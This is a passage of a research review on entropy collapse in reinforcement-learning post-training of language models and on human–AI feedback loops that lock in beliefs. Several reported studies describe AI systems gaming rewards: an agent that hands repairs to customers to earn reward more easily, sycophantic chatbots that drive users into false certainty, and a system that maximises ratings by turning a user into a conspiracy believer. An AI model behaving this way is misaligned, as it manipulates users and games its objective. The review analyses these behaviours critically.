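Jia and colleagues propose looking at how hard training pushes instead of how much uncertainty is left. With a KL penalty of strength β, the target policy is, as before, proportional to the reference probability times e^(reward/β). For a better and a worse answer with rewards r⁺ and r⁻, the log-odds gap in the target therefore exceeds the gap in the reference by

κ = (r⁺ − r⁻)/β.

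With rewards of 1 and 0 and a typical β of 0.001, the sharpness factor κ is 1,000, so the target multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^1000, or about 2 × 10^434. No model gets anywhere near that target, so the number describes only the direction and strength of training's pull on the model.

Many methods don't follow this formula exactly, because they rescale advantages and clip updates. For these, the researchers measure an effective sharpness by calculating how much each update changes the log-odds gap between the best and worst answers in a group.

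To see what κ does, they trained Qwen3-8B with DrGRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, at three settings.

| Difference in reward | β | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 |

Accuracy levelled off earlier when κ was larger, but a smaller κ gave lower final accuracy. Weakening reinforcement uniformly therefore delayed convergence without improving the result, at least within the length of these runs.

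A log-odds gap of 7 already corresponds to a probability of 99.9%, so even κ = 200 sets a target of near certainty. All three runs therefore had practically the same target, and their differences must have come from how training approached it. The settings also changed the reward scale and anchor strength together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The same idea may explain why training in stages with resets, described in the section on fixed references, gave a higher true reward than the equivalent single stage with a weaker anchor. If rewards differ by 1, each of five stages at β = 0.5 has κ = 2, while a single stage at β = 0.1 has κ = 10. Training in stages moves the model the same distance in smaller steps and collects fresh answers along the way. Nobody has shown that this is the cause of the higher reward.

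In a further analysis, entropy lost most of its power to predict accuracy ten steps ahead once κ was also included. This evidence is weak because the analysis pooled only three settings and did not account for how far training had progressed.

### Reward budgeting

If uniform weakening doesn't help, a trainer could weaken reinforcement only where the model has little left to learn. Jia and colleagues do this by giving each question a fixed total reward, which its correct answers share. The steps for each question are:

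1. Sample G answers and score them.
2. Subtract the lowest score in the group from every score.
3. If all the results are zero, skip the question.
4. Otherwise, divide each result by their sum, so that the rewards add up to 1.
5. Subtract the average reward, 1/G, to get the advantages.

When answers are either right or wrong and k of G answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1/k − 1/G and each wrong one gets −1/G. The difference is 1/k, so it shrinks as the model gets better at the question.

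If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it receives the whole budget and has an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If seven are correct, each receives a seventh of the budget and has an advantage of 1/7 − 1/8, or about 0.018.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Reward budgeting: correct / wrong | DrGRPO: correct / wrong | GRPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
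| 4 | 0.125 / −0.125 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.018 / −0.125 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.38 / −2.65 |

GRPO pushes right and wrong answers apart just as hard when seven are correct as when one is, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is equally small in both cases. With β = 0.001, κ is about 3,000 for GRPO either way. For reward budgeting, κ falls from 1,000 with one correct answer to 143 with seven.

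The researchers also worked out what the method is implicitly trying to maximise. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, then for groups of eight the average update, before clipping, follows the slope of

f(p) = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^m] / m, summed from m = 1 to 7.

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of m answers is correct. Reward budgeting therefore puts more weight on getting a question right at all than on getting it right every time. An extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 5.2 units at p = 10% but only 1.1 at p = 90%. Scoring songs by the square root of their likes follows the same principle.

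But the method doesn't distinguish between two correct answers. In the example with methods A and B, it would change how fast training on that question went but not the mix of answers at each stage, so A would still have about 93% when guesses had fallen to 2%. It protects variety mainly by moving effort from easy questions to hard ones.

Jia and colleagues added reward budgeting to six training methods and tested two models on five benchmarks. One of the methods, GSPO, adjusts whole answers instead of single tokens. The table gives average scores. The researchers describe the Qwen3-8B scores as average accuracy over eight answers per problem. For the smaller Llama model, they count a problem as solved if at least one of eight answers was correct, so the two models' scores aren't comparable.

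| Training method | Qwen3-8B | With budgeting | Llama3.2-3B | With budgeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.9% | 66.5% | 19.8% | 23.9% |
| DrGRPO | 60.1% | 63.3% | 24.7% | 30.5% |
| GSPO | 59.4% | 63.7% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| DAPO | 61.9% | 66.6% | 24.0% | 26.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 58.0% | 62.4% | 23.3% | 28.0% |
| KL-Cov | 61.1% | 66.0% | 25.1% | 29.9% |

The average rose in all twelve comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance. The individual gains are less certain. The largest gain on AIME was 10 points, or three more of the 30 problems solved. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the largest was 12.5 points, or five more solved. Each setting had only one training run, and another random seed might easily change the outcome on a few problems.

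The Qwen scores may also have been calculated differently than described. Every AIME score is a whole number of problems out of 30, but an average over eight answers should often fall between whole numbers.

A separate test with GRPO on Qwen3-8B checked whether any of the gain came from the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

| | Without budgeting | With budgeting |
|---|---|---|
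| With KL penalty | 59.87% | 66.53% |
| Without KL penalty | 60.27% | 65.65% |

Budgeting added 6.7 points with the penalty and 5.4 without it, while the penalty made less than a point of difference. With β at 0.001, the penalty was probably too weak to matter much.

Entropy usually fell further with reward budgeting than without it, even though accuracy rose. This is the clearest evidence that a model doesn't need to keep its entropy high to avoid a low plateau. The tests covered only groups of eight and questions with checkable answers, so they don't show how well the method works with a reward model that makes mistakes.

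### The case for controlling entropy anyway

In the same table, Clip-Cov did worse than DAPO on both models, while KL-Cov did slightly worse on one and slightly better on the other. STARE provides better support for entropy control because its correction stays on throughout training and the runs are much longer. Jia and colleagues' test ended after 1,000 steps, roughly when Luo and colleagues' baseline was beginning to level off. In another experiment by Luo and colleagues, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, STARE brought entropy back up starting around step 3,500, and accuracy on both AIME sets improved as entropy rose.

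However, STARE changes which tokens get credit as well as how much entropy the model keeps. Luo and colleagues tried eight ways of reweighting tokens to slow the loss of entropy. All eight prevented entropy collapse and beat the baseline on AIME 2024, but the gains ranged from 2.5 to 7.1 points, so the choice of tokens evidently matters too.

In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by comparing an entropy bonus on all tokens with one concentrated on points where the model has several likely options. Their method also adds a penalty if entropy at those points falls below a floor. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and scored it by the average accuracy of single answers and by majority vote, where the most common of 8 to 32 answers counts.

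| Method | Single answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 35.5% |
| Entropy bonus on all tokens | 31.1% | 37.0% |
| Bonus at decision points, plus floor | 32.7% | 41.6% |

Applying a bonus everywhere helped little, much as in Jia and colleagues' test. A targeted bonus helped more, but mainly improved majority-vote results, so it is more useful to someone who can generate many answers per question than to someone who wants only one.

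Total entropy is a poor guide to which method works best. EAPO was more accurate than two other methods that use entropy to assign credit, though it ended training with lower entropy than both. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the 500 problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method. None of the accuracy rankings matched the entropy ranking.

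*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes experiments on one or a few graphics processors. In some runs, the model learned productively at low entropy, while in others it made no progress even though entropy stayed healthy. Entropy collapse was still a problem, however. One search agent lost its entropy by step 30, and in the next two versions entropy grew out of control instead. Loosening the upper clipping limit wasn't enough by itself, and the swings finally shrank in the fifth version, which used Clip-Cov.

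A developer who sees entropy fall should therefore check whether accuracy on new questions is still rising, and whether the groups still contain both right and wrong answers, before trying to raise entropy. The remedies also seem compatible, since reward budgeting moves credit between questions while Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain particular tokens. Adding reward budgeting to Clip-Cov and KL-Cov raised their Qwen averages by 4.4 and 4.9 points, respectively.

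### Agents that stop asking

In most of these experiments, the question contains all the information the model needs. An agent that diagnoses a patient or repairs a customer's phone line has to obtain information first, which gives it another way to get stuck. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* that agents trained only on the final result can get better scores without learning to ask better questions.

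Such an agent must ask questions that bring out useful facts and revise its opinion when it hears the answers. Weakness in either skill makes it harder for training to improve the other. If the agent is bad at revising, a good question doesn't improve the final result, so training doesn't reinforce asking it. An agent that asks poor questions gets answers with little worth learning, and so gets no practice at revising.

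Zou and colleagues tested the first half of this argument by keeping an agent's questions fixed and replacing the part that interprets the answers with a better one, such as a stronger model. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the reward, which shows that the agent had been asking useful questions but failing to make good use of the answers.

For the second half, they used MediQ, a test in which the agent questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. They replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown" and measured how much accuracy fell.

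| | Real replies | All replies "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

After training, the agent was much more accurate, but it depended only half as much on what the patient told it and stuck to its first opinion more often. Training had apparently taught it to guess well from the opening description, which could not be seen from the rising score alone.

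The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, the most each skill can improve in one update is proportional to the current levels of the two skills. An agent that starts low in both therefore improves slowly. If the limit were 1% growth per update, a tenfold improvement would take at least 231 updates. Self-locking in this sense is weaker than lock-in, because the proof sets a minimum time to escape but doesn't show that escape is impossible. But a developer may stop training long before the agent escapes.

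Sampling more answers per question doesn't solve the problem, since Zou and colleagues also saw it with GRPO and GSPO. Their remedy, AREW, adds feedback on each step. A question the agent asks gets +1 if it brought out new information and −1 if it didn't. A revision gets +1 if it raised the agent's confidence in the correct answer, which the trainer knows, and −1 if it lowered that confidence. AREW then moves credit from the bad steps to the good ones within a conversation. If one of four questions was useful, that question gains a bonus of λ and the other three lose λ/3 each. The adjustments add up to zero, and the reward for the final result stays the same.

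AREW beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with feedback on both skills. In the first task, the agent has to work out a user's hidden preferences by asking them to compare items.

| Task | Ordinary training | With AREW |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden preferences, three attributes per question | 11.0% | 77.7% |
| Medical diagnosis (MediQ) | 63.5% | 70.8% |
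| Technical troubleshooting, hard version | 31.0% | 49.0% |

The gain of 66.7 points in the first row is the largest in the study, and most gains were far smaller. In theory, the step labels only have to be right more often than wrong, after weighting each step by its importance. Zou and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping labels in the preference task with another model. The score fell from 80.3% to 40.0% with 10% of labels flipped, but was 65.0% with 20% flipped. Labels carry no information when half are flipped, yet the score was still 30.3%, against 18.3% for ordinary training. Results evidently vary a lot between runs, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

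The last test used τ²-bench, a simulation of telephone customer service in which both the agent and the customer can carry out repairs. Under ordinary training, the agent soon learned that talking the customer through a repair was the easiest way to earn a reward. It increasingly did this and used its own tools less, so it remained poor at fixing the faults that only it could fix. With AREW, it kept using its tools, and after 70 steps the average reward was 0.50 instead of 0.20. In a simpler version without a customer, the positive labels came from the benchmark's list of expected actions. Such labels will be harder to get for tasks where nobody has listed the right steps in advance.

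## What happens when people are part of the loop?

Developers train chatbots partly on what people write, people pick up ideas from chatbots, and some of those ideas end up in the text that trains the next version. Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis is that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs. They support it with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real chatbot conversations.

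### How double-counting creates false confidence

In the model, one AI adviser and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone takes one measurement with some random error. The users talk only to the adviser.

Each participant holds two beliefs. The private belief is the average of their own measurements. The aggregate belief combines that average with what they have heard, and is the only one others can see. Every belief has a claimed precision, counted in measurements. If you have taken 10 measurements and fully trust a friend who claims 30, you give your own average a quarter of the weight and then claim a precision of 40.

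Trust weights discount these claims. The adviser multiplies each user's claimed precision by λ₁, and each user multiplies the adviser's by λ₂. The trust matrix lists these weights, with a row for each listener and a column for each speaker. The adviser's row contains λ₁ for every user, the adviser's column contains λ₂ for every user, and all other entries are zero. In each round, claimed precision changes as follows:

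user's new precision = user's own measurements + λ₂ × adviser's old precision

adviser's new precision = adviser's own measurements + (N − 1)λ₁ × one user's old precision

The mistake is that both sides treat what they hear as independent evidence. A user's measurements enter the adviser's belief and come back as part of its advice, and the user counts them again. Every two rounds, the loop multiplies claimed precision by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. This is the gain of a linear loop in which new measurements are the outside push, so the threshold is

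(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

With 100 users, trust weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to cross it.

The table shows the results of running the equations for 100 rounds, during which the 101 participants take 10,100 measurements. The last column shows how many measurements a plain average would need to match the accuracy of a user's aggregate belief.

| Trust weight on both sides | Gain over two rounds | Precision a user claims | Precision the belief deserves |
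|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 520 | 1,900 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 2,800 | 4,400 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 830,000 | 1,300 |

At 0.09, users are less confident than they could be because they discount so much of what they hear. At 0.11, each user is as confident as if the group had taken about 80 times as many measurements as it has. The loop also amplifies the oldest evidence most, so each round's measurements end up counting about 9% less than the previous round's. As a result, however long the group keeps measuring, its belief stays about as accurate as 1,300 measurements would make it.

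The proof in the appendix shows that, above the threshold, the aggregate belief never reaches the truth. The printed theorem states this result with the symbol for private beliefs, which must be an error, because the average of someone's own measurements approaches the truth whatever anyone else says.

"False" also means only that the final estimate isn't exactly right. With trust weights of 0.11, if a single measurement is typically off by 10 units, the group's final belief is typically off by about 0.3 units. The greater danger is that the group becomes so confident that it would hardly react to new measurements if the true value later changed.

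### Does trust stay fixed as groups grow?

If the trust weights stay fixed, the threshold becomes easier to cross as users are added. With a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough to cross it. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to lower their trust as a group gets larger. For example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private conversation with five friends.

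The adviser may also average its users' opinions instead of adding up their evidence. Each user then gets a weight of 1/(N − 1), and the number of users cancels out of the threshold. Lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that users trust the adviser more than they trust themselves. Some users may do this on some subjects, but it is a much stronger condition than a weight of 0.1. The threshold therefore depends on how training combines opinions, which the model doesn't specify.

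In an extension of the theorem, lock-in still occurs if users' trust weights differ and change slowly, as long as the sum of λ₁λ₂ over all users stays above 1 by some fixed margin. A few sceptical users would therefore not prevent lock-in.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which views change only through averaging. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages the views of the people around them with the output of an AI, which moves towards a weighted average of everyone's views. The population always reaches a consensus, but that consensus may give some people's evidence too much weight. For example, if members of a majority listen mostly to one another, the consensus can give too little weight to the evidence of a minority that knows just as much.

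They prove that a fast-updating AI can't reliably correct this. If nobody knows exactly who listens to whom, essentially no choice of training weights improves the consensus in every plausible case, but such weights do exist if the AI updates slowly enough. A short calculation from their equations helps explain why. Suppose everyone gives the AI a weight β and the AI replaces a fraction r of its output each round. Its first snapshot of opinion, taken before it has influenced anyone, then has a direct share of β/(β + r) in the final consensus. With β = 0.2, that share is 20% if r is 0.8 and 80% if r is 0.05.

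A slowly updated AI therefore preserves an earlier snapshot, whether that snapshot is biased or fair. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that separate AIs for separate topics, each trained on the people who know that topic, improve learning in every case they model. Replacing them with a single global AI worsens learning on at least one topic. The paper is purely theoretical, so neither slow updating nor separate AIs have experimental support yet.

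### Simulated opinions

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to see whether a similar loop appears when beliefs are sentences instead of numbers. Each agent held an opinion on a question from Reddit's debate forum r/ChangeMyView, consulted an "authority", and then revised its opinion. The authority was the same model and took its views from the group. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

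Diversity of opinion fell on all four topics, and the groups' opinions ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, opinions began in two camps, averaging near 0.5, but after 200 rounds they were tightly clustered around 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority as an expert, limited opinions to fewer than ten words, and told agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. The simulation introduced no new evidence, so it shows opinions converging but doesn't test whether contrary evidence could have changed them again.

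### What happened when ChatGPT was updated

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues had a language model extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, then arranged them in a tree that groups similar concepts into ever larger clusters. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

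Their measure, lineage diversity, starts by drawing two concepts at random from people's messages and finding the smallest cluster that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and C the number in that cluster, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/C) / log T.

The result is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. At 0.5, a typical pair falls within about 1/2,300 of the tree.

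Over the year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper model. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both. They suggest that people may also find more uses for a chatbot as they get to know it, which would raise diversity.

They then checked whether the trend bent on the days when the website switched to a new version of a model. They had enough data for three switches, and the trend in their main measure of diversity bent downwards at all three. By another measure, topic entropy, diversity seemed to rise after one of the switches (p = 0.06, meaning a 6% chance of a result at least this large if the switch had no effect).

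A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users (181 to 272, depending on the measure) and controlled for time, language and other factors. The table shows each update's estimated effect, converted into standard deviations of the variation that those factors leave unexplained.

| Measure of diversity | Change per update (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage, all messages | −0.03 | 0.50 |
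| Lineage, without automated messages | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Lineage, value-related concepts | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Depth of shared cluster, value-related concepts | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Topic entropy, value-related concepts | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Difference between conversations, value-related concepts | −0.11 | 0.03 |

All six estimates are negative, though one is practically zero and none is large. The measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent tests would be.

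The bigger problem is that a new version can differ from the old one in style, ability, and willingness to discuss certain subjects. Qiu and colleagues argue that outside influences usually change smoothly, so a sudden bend points to the update itself. But if the new version refused more political questions, people would ask fewer of them, and diversity would fall even if the developer had never trained on users' opinions. The bends could therefore show that chatbots influence people without showing that there is a loop. Two of the three new versions also carry the same date, 25 January, so their bends may share a cause.

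The measure also tracks the topics people write about rather than their opinions. Two users who argue opposite sides of the same question would score as similar, and one user who asks about both religion and taxes would score as diverse. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and recommend randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### Experiments on shared bias

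Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran randomised experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

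The researchers then showed the network's answers to 50 new people, who had to answer each question themselves first. Before seeing any of its answers, they said "more sad" 49.9% of the time on average. This rose to 56.3% while they worked with the network.

Other groups of 50 received answers from people instead, or were told the wrong source.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block | Switched after a disagreement |
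|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | Another person | No significant rise | No significant rise | 11.3% |

The experiment in the second row directly tested the effect of lower trust. When participants thought the AI's answers came from a person, they switched half as often and picked up less of the bias, though still some.

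A bias of 3 points in people became 15 points in the network, which then added 6.4 points to the next group's judgements. One trip around the loop therefore roughly doubled the bias. But Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on the second group's judgements, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing.

Most of the amplification came from the network and depended on noisy data. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with 3% of them switched to "more sad", it reproduced a bias of exactly 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same small bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Cleaner training labels might therefore weaken the loop considerably, but the researchers tested this only on the network, not on people who then used it.

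A second experiment suggests a much lower gain. People estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, alongside an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high. Their estimates shifted by about 2 points among 120 participants, and by about 5 points among 50 others who worked with the algorithm for longer. People absorbed roughly a tenth to a fifth of the algorithm's bias. The bias would fade unless the next AI amplified people's bias at least fivefold, as the network did with the noisy face judgements.

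An accurate algorithm had the opposite effect, reducing people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that showed White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before viewing such pictures and 38.2% of the time afterward. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no significant change. The researchers didn't test how long the effect lasts.

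In the first two experiments, the learned bias appeared in answers that people gave before they saw the AI's answer to the same question. Asking users for their opinion first therefore doesn't guarantee independent evidence, because earlier conversations with the AI may already have changed that opinion. Better sources would be people who haven't used the system, or facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a repair worked.

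### A loop within one conversation

A chatbot that flatters its users can create a faster loop without any retraining. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who follows the rules of probability perfectly. The user states an opinion, a sycophantic chatbot replies with something that supports it, and the user becomes more confident and says so. The paper counts how often the user becomes at least 99% sure of something false.

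Impartial chatbots almost never caused false certainty, and it became more frequent as sycophancy increased. A chatbot that invented facts without trying to agree with the user also caused some false certainty, but one that invented facts to please the user caused significantly more. The difference comes from the loop, since only the second chatbot's inventions depend on what the user just said.

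Sycophancy may also increase trust, which the lock-in model treats as given. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers are common in leading chatbots. These answers made people trust and depend on the AI more, and made them less willing to take responsibility or repair conflicts with others. If agreement raises trust and trust makes agreement more persuasive, a loop that starts below the threshold could cross it.

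### Holding people to old preferences

A system can also lock in what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a user called Bob. Bob naturally dislikes conspiracy theories and rates each one the system shows him at −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer who rates each one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to disliking them.

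Suppose a developer trains the system to maximise the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 once and +100 nine times, for a total of 800. The best strategy is therefore to make Bob a believer, even though he objected at the start.

An obvious remedy is to record Bob's preferences once and train on those. This works if the developer records them while he is in his natural state. If he is already a believer, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, which keeps him a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In their more everyday example, a therapy chatbot learns a client's preferences while the client still endorses unhealthy habits of thought, then keeps encouraging those habits.

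Anchoring the system to a fixed record of Bob's preferences prevents it from gaining by changing what he wants, but the system then also ignores any change of mind he would welcome. If the developer updates the record often, the system can gain by influencing what goes into it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards the system for unwanted influence on people or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations. Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

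It would help if the developer turned the system off for a while and then asked Bob again. He would answer in his natural state, giving independent evidence about his preferences, but only if the system's influence had worn off. Carroll and colleagues' analysis is theoretical and doesn't test any of these remedies on real users.

### Does early help narrow later search?

An AI might also reduce people's exploration by giving them an answer before they have thought of alternatives. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) models someone who learns for two equally long periods, with an AI's help in only one. The model tracks breadth, the range of approaches the person has found alone, and compression, how strongly the person sticks to the AI's approach. Breadth grows at rate ρ when there is no help. Compression grows during help, especially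 when breadth is low, and fades at rate δ.

Both schedules end with the same breadth and include the same amount of help, but early help leaves e^((ρ − δ)L) times as much compression as late help, where L is the length of each period. With two-hour periods, ρ = 1 and δ = 0.2 per hour, early help leaves about five times as much. If compression fades faster than breadth grows, late help leaves more, because the effect of early help has had time to wear off. With δ = 2 per hour, for example, late help leaves about seven times as much.

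Much of this result follows from the assumption that help narrows people more when they have few ideas of their own. The effect is also temporary, so it isn't lock-in. At δ = 0.2 per hour, the compression halves every three and a half hours after the help ends. Battu proposes an experiment in which people get identical help either immediately or after exploring alone, then solve related problems without help. No one appears to have run it yet.

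The closest tests mostly measure what people produce during the task. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o at different times. The table shows average essay scores, which mainly reflect the number of valid arguments.

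| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Early help from the chatbot was useful when time was short. With 30 minutes, people who started on their own scored about one point higher, but none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant. There was clearer evidence that the effect of when people got help depended on how much time they had. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

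This experiment also suggests that an AI might weaken a loop by showing alternatives. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those without it, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. They had formed their own view first, and the chatbot then apparently helped them see other sides.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people think of arguments for a health claim, with GPT-4 available either from the start or only after they had written three ideas of their own. Those who used it from the start produced ideas more similar to the AI's, with an average similarity score of 0.90 compared with 0.65. They also had fewer ideas (3.9 compared with 5.6), though this difference could be due to chance. Some of the difference in similarity comes from the study's design, because people can't copy suggestions they haven't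 seen yet. The variety of each person's own ideas didn't differ significantly between the groups.

A study by Kumar and colleagues, which Zhi and colleagues cite, comes closer to testing lasting effects. Students practised mathematics problems and later took a test. An AI's explanations improved their scores most when they had tried the problems themselves first. This supports delaying help, but the test measured whether students answered correctly, not how widely they searched for answers.

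Studies of ordinary coursework are harder to interpret. According to *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), Lepp and Kaimre found in 2025 that programming students who used AI more frequently did worse in exams taken without it. But students who are already struggling may ask AI for more help, so AI use isn't necessarily the cause of the lower scores.

In a second theoretical paper, *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026), the loss can become permanent. In the model, exploring maintains people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and they lose that ability when an AI explores for them. Battu assumes that the ability is harder to rebuild when little of it remains, because people then lack mentors, routines and basic skills. This creates a tipping point below which the ability keeps declining even after people stop using the AI. Without that assumption,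 they would recover gradually.

In Battu's illustrative settings, the ability starts to collapse once AI use exceeds 58% of its maximum. If people gave up the AI completely, they would still recover as long as at least about 5% of the ability remained. An AI that asks users for their own diagnosis first, or offers competing explanations, could even increase exploration in this model. Battu suggests testing the theory by bringing groups to the same level of AI use by different routes and then giving them unfamiliar problems. If only their current use mattered, the groups would perform equally well.

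## How can researchers tell useful convergence from lock-in?

Ant colonies, language models and some of ChatGPT's users became less varied in the studies described so far. But a system also becomes less varied when it learns the right answer. To tell this useful convergence from lock-in, researchers can measure how concentrated the system's choices are, which problems it can still solve, how much it has left to discover, and how quickly it changes course when the evidence changes.

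### How concentrated are the choices?

Suppose an AI agent has four methods for repairing computer programs and uses them in 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of cases. In natural logarithms, the entropy of its choices is

−0.97 ln 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.17.

Raising e to this power gives the effective number of options, here 1.18. If the agent used all four methods equally often, the effective number would be 4.

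Ant search has a measure of its own, the branching factor. As Raghavendra and Prasanna Kumar (2012), in *Statistical Approach for Selecting Elite Ants*, define it, the program counts the links at each city whose trail is stronger than

τmin + λ(τmax − τmin),

where τmin and τmax are the weakest and strongest trails there, and then averages over the cities. If we treat the agent's shares as trails and set λ to 0.05, the threshold is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.058, and only one method passes it.

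| Measure | Shares 97 / 1 / 1 / 1 | Shares 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (natural log) | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Effective number of options | 1.18 | 3.60 |
| Largest share | 97% | 40% |
| Branching factor | 1 | 3 |

The middle column fits an agent whose favourite method works 90% of the time while the others work 50% of the time. It also fits an agent that got stuck after early luck with a method that works 60% of the time, when a neglected one would work 90% of the time. As with the three music apps, none of these measures can distinguish the two cases. A branching factor near 1, which Raghavendra and Prasanna Kumar take as a sign that the ants "have found the better path", also occurs when ants have stagnated on a bad tour.

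The result also depends on what researchers count. In the 100-city example, the branching factor is 1 at every city once the ants have converged, yet the average ant still leaves the best tour about three times. A router that sends every mathematics question to one model and every legal question to another has an effective number of 1 for each question, but 2 overall if the two kinds are equally common.

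Shares are more useful for estimating how quickly a system could discover a mistake. A method with a 1% share gets about ten tries in 1,000 repairs. If it works half the time, the standard error of its estimated success rate after ten tries is 16 percentage points. Reducing the error to 5 points takes 100 tries, or about 10,000 repairs.

### Counting only valid diversity

Entropy rises as a model's answers become more varied, even if the added answers are wrong. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore propose effective entropy, which sums −π ln π over only the correct answers, where π is the probability of each answer. Suppose one model spreads its answers evenly over two correct solutions and 98 wrong ones, and another uses each of the two correct solutions half the time. Ordinary entropy is higher for the first model (4.61 versus 0.69), but effective entropy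 is higher for the second, which is always correct (0.69 versus 0.09).

But effective entropy mixes how often a model is right with how varied its right answers are. If p is the probability of a correct answer and H is the entropy among the correct answers alone, it equals

pH − p ln p.

A model that gives one correct solution 37% of the time and is otherwise wrong scores 0.37. A model that is always right but splits its answers 97 to 3 between two solutions scores 0.13. A model that always gives the same correct solution scores 0, as does one that is always wrong.

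In long answers, accuracy affects effective entropy far more than variety does. A particular solution of 1,000 tokens might have a probability of around e^−300, so one more percentage point of accuracy adds about 3 to effective entropy. If a model is right half the time, dividing its correct answers evenly between two methods instead of one adds only about 0.35. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure mixes accuracy with variety, and they count distinct strategies separately. When they compared equal numbers of correct answers, training with effective entropy as an additional goal led to a larger number of distinct strategies.

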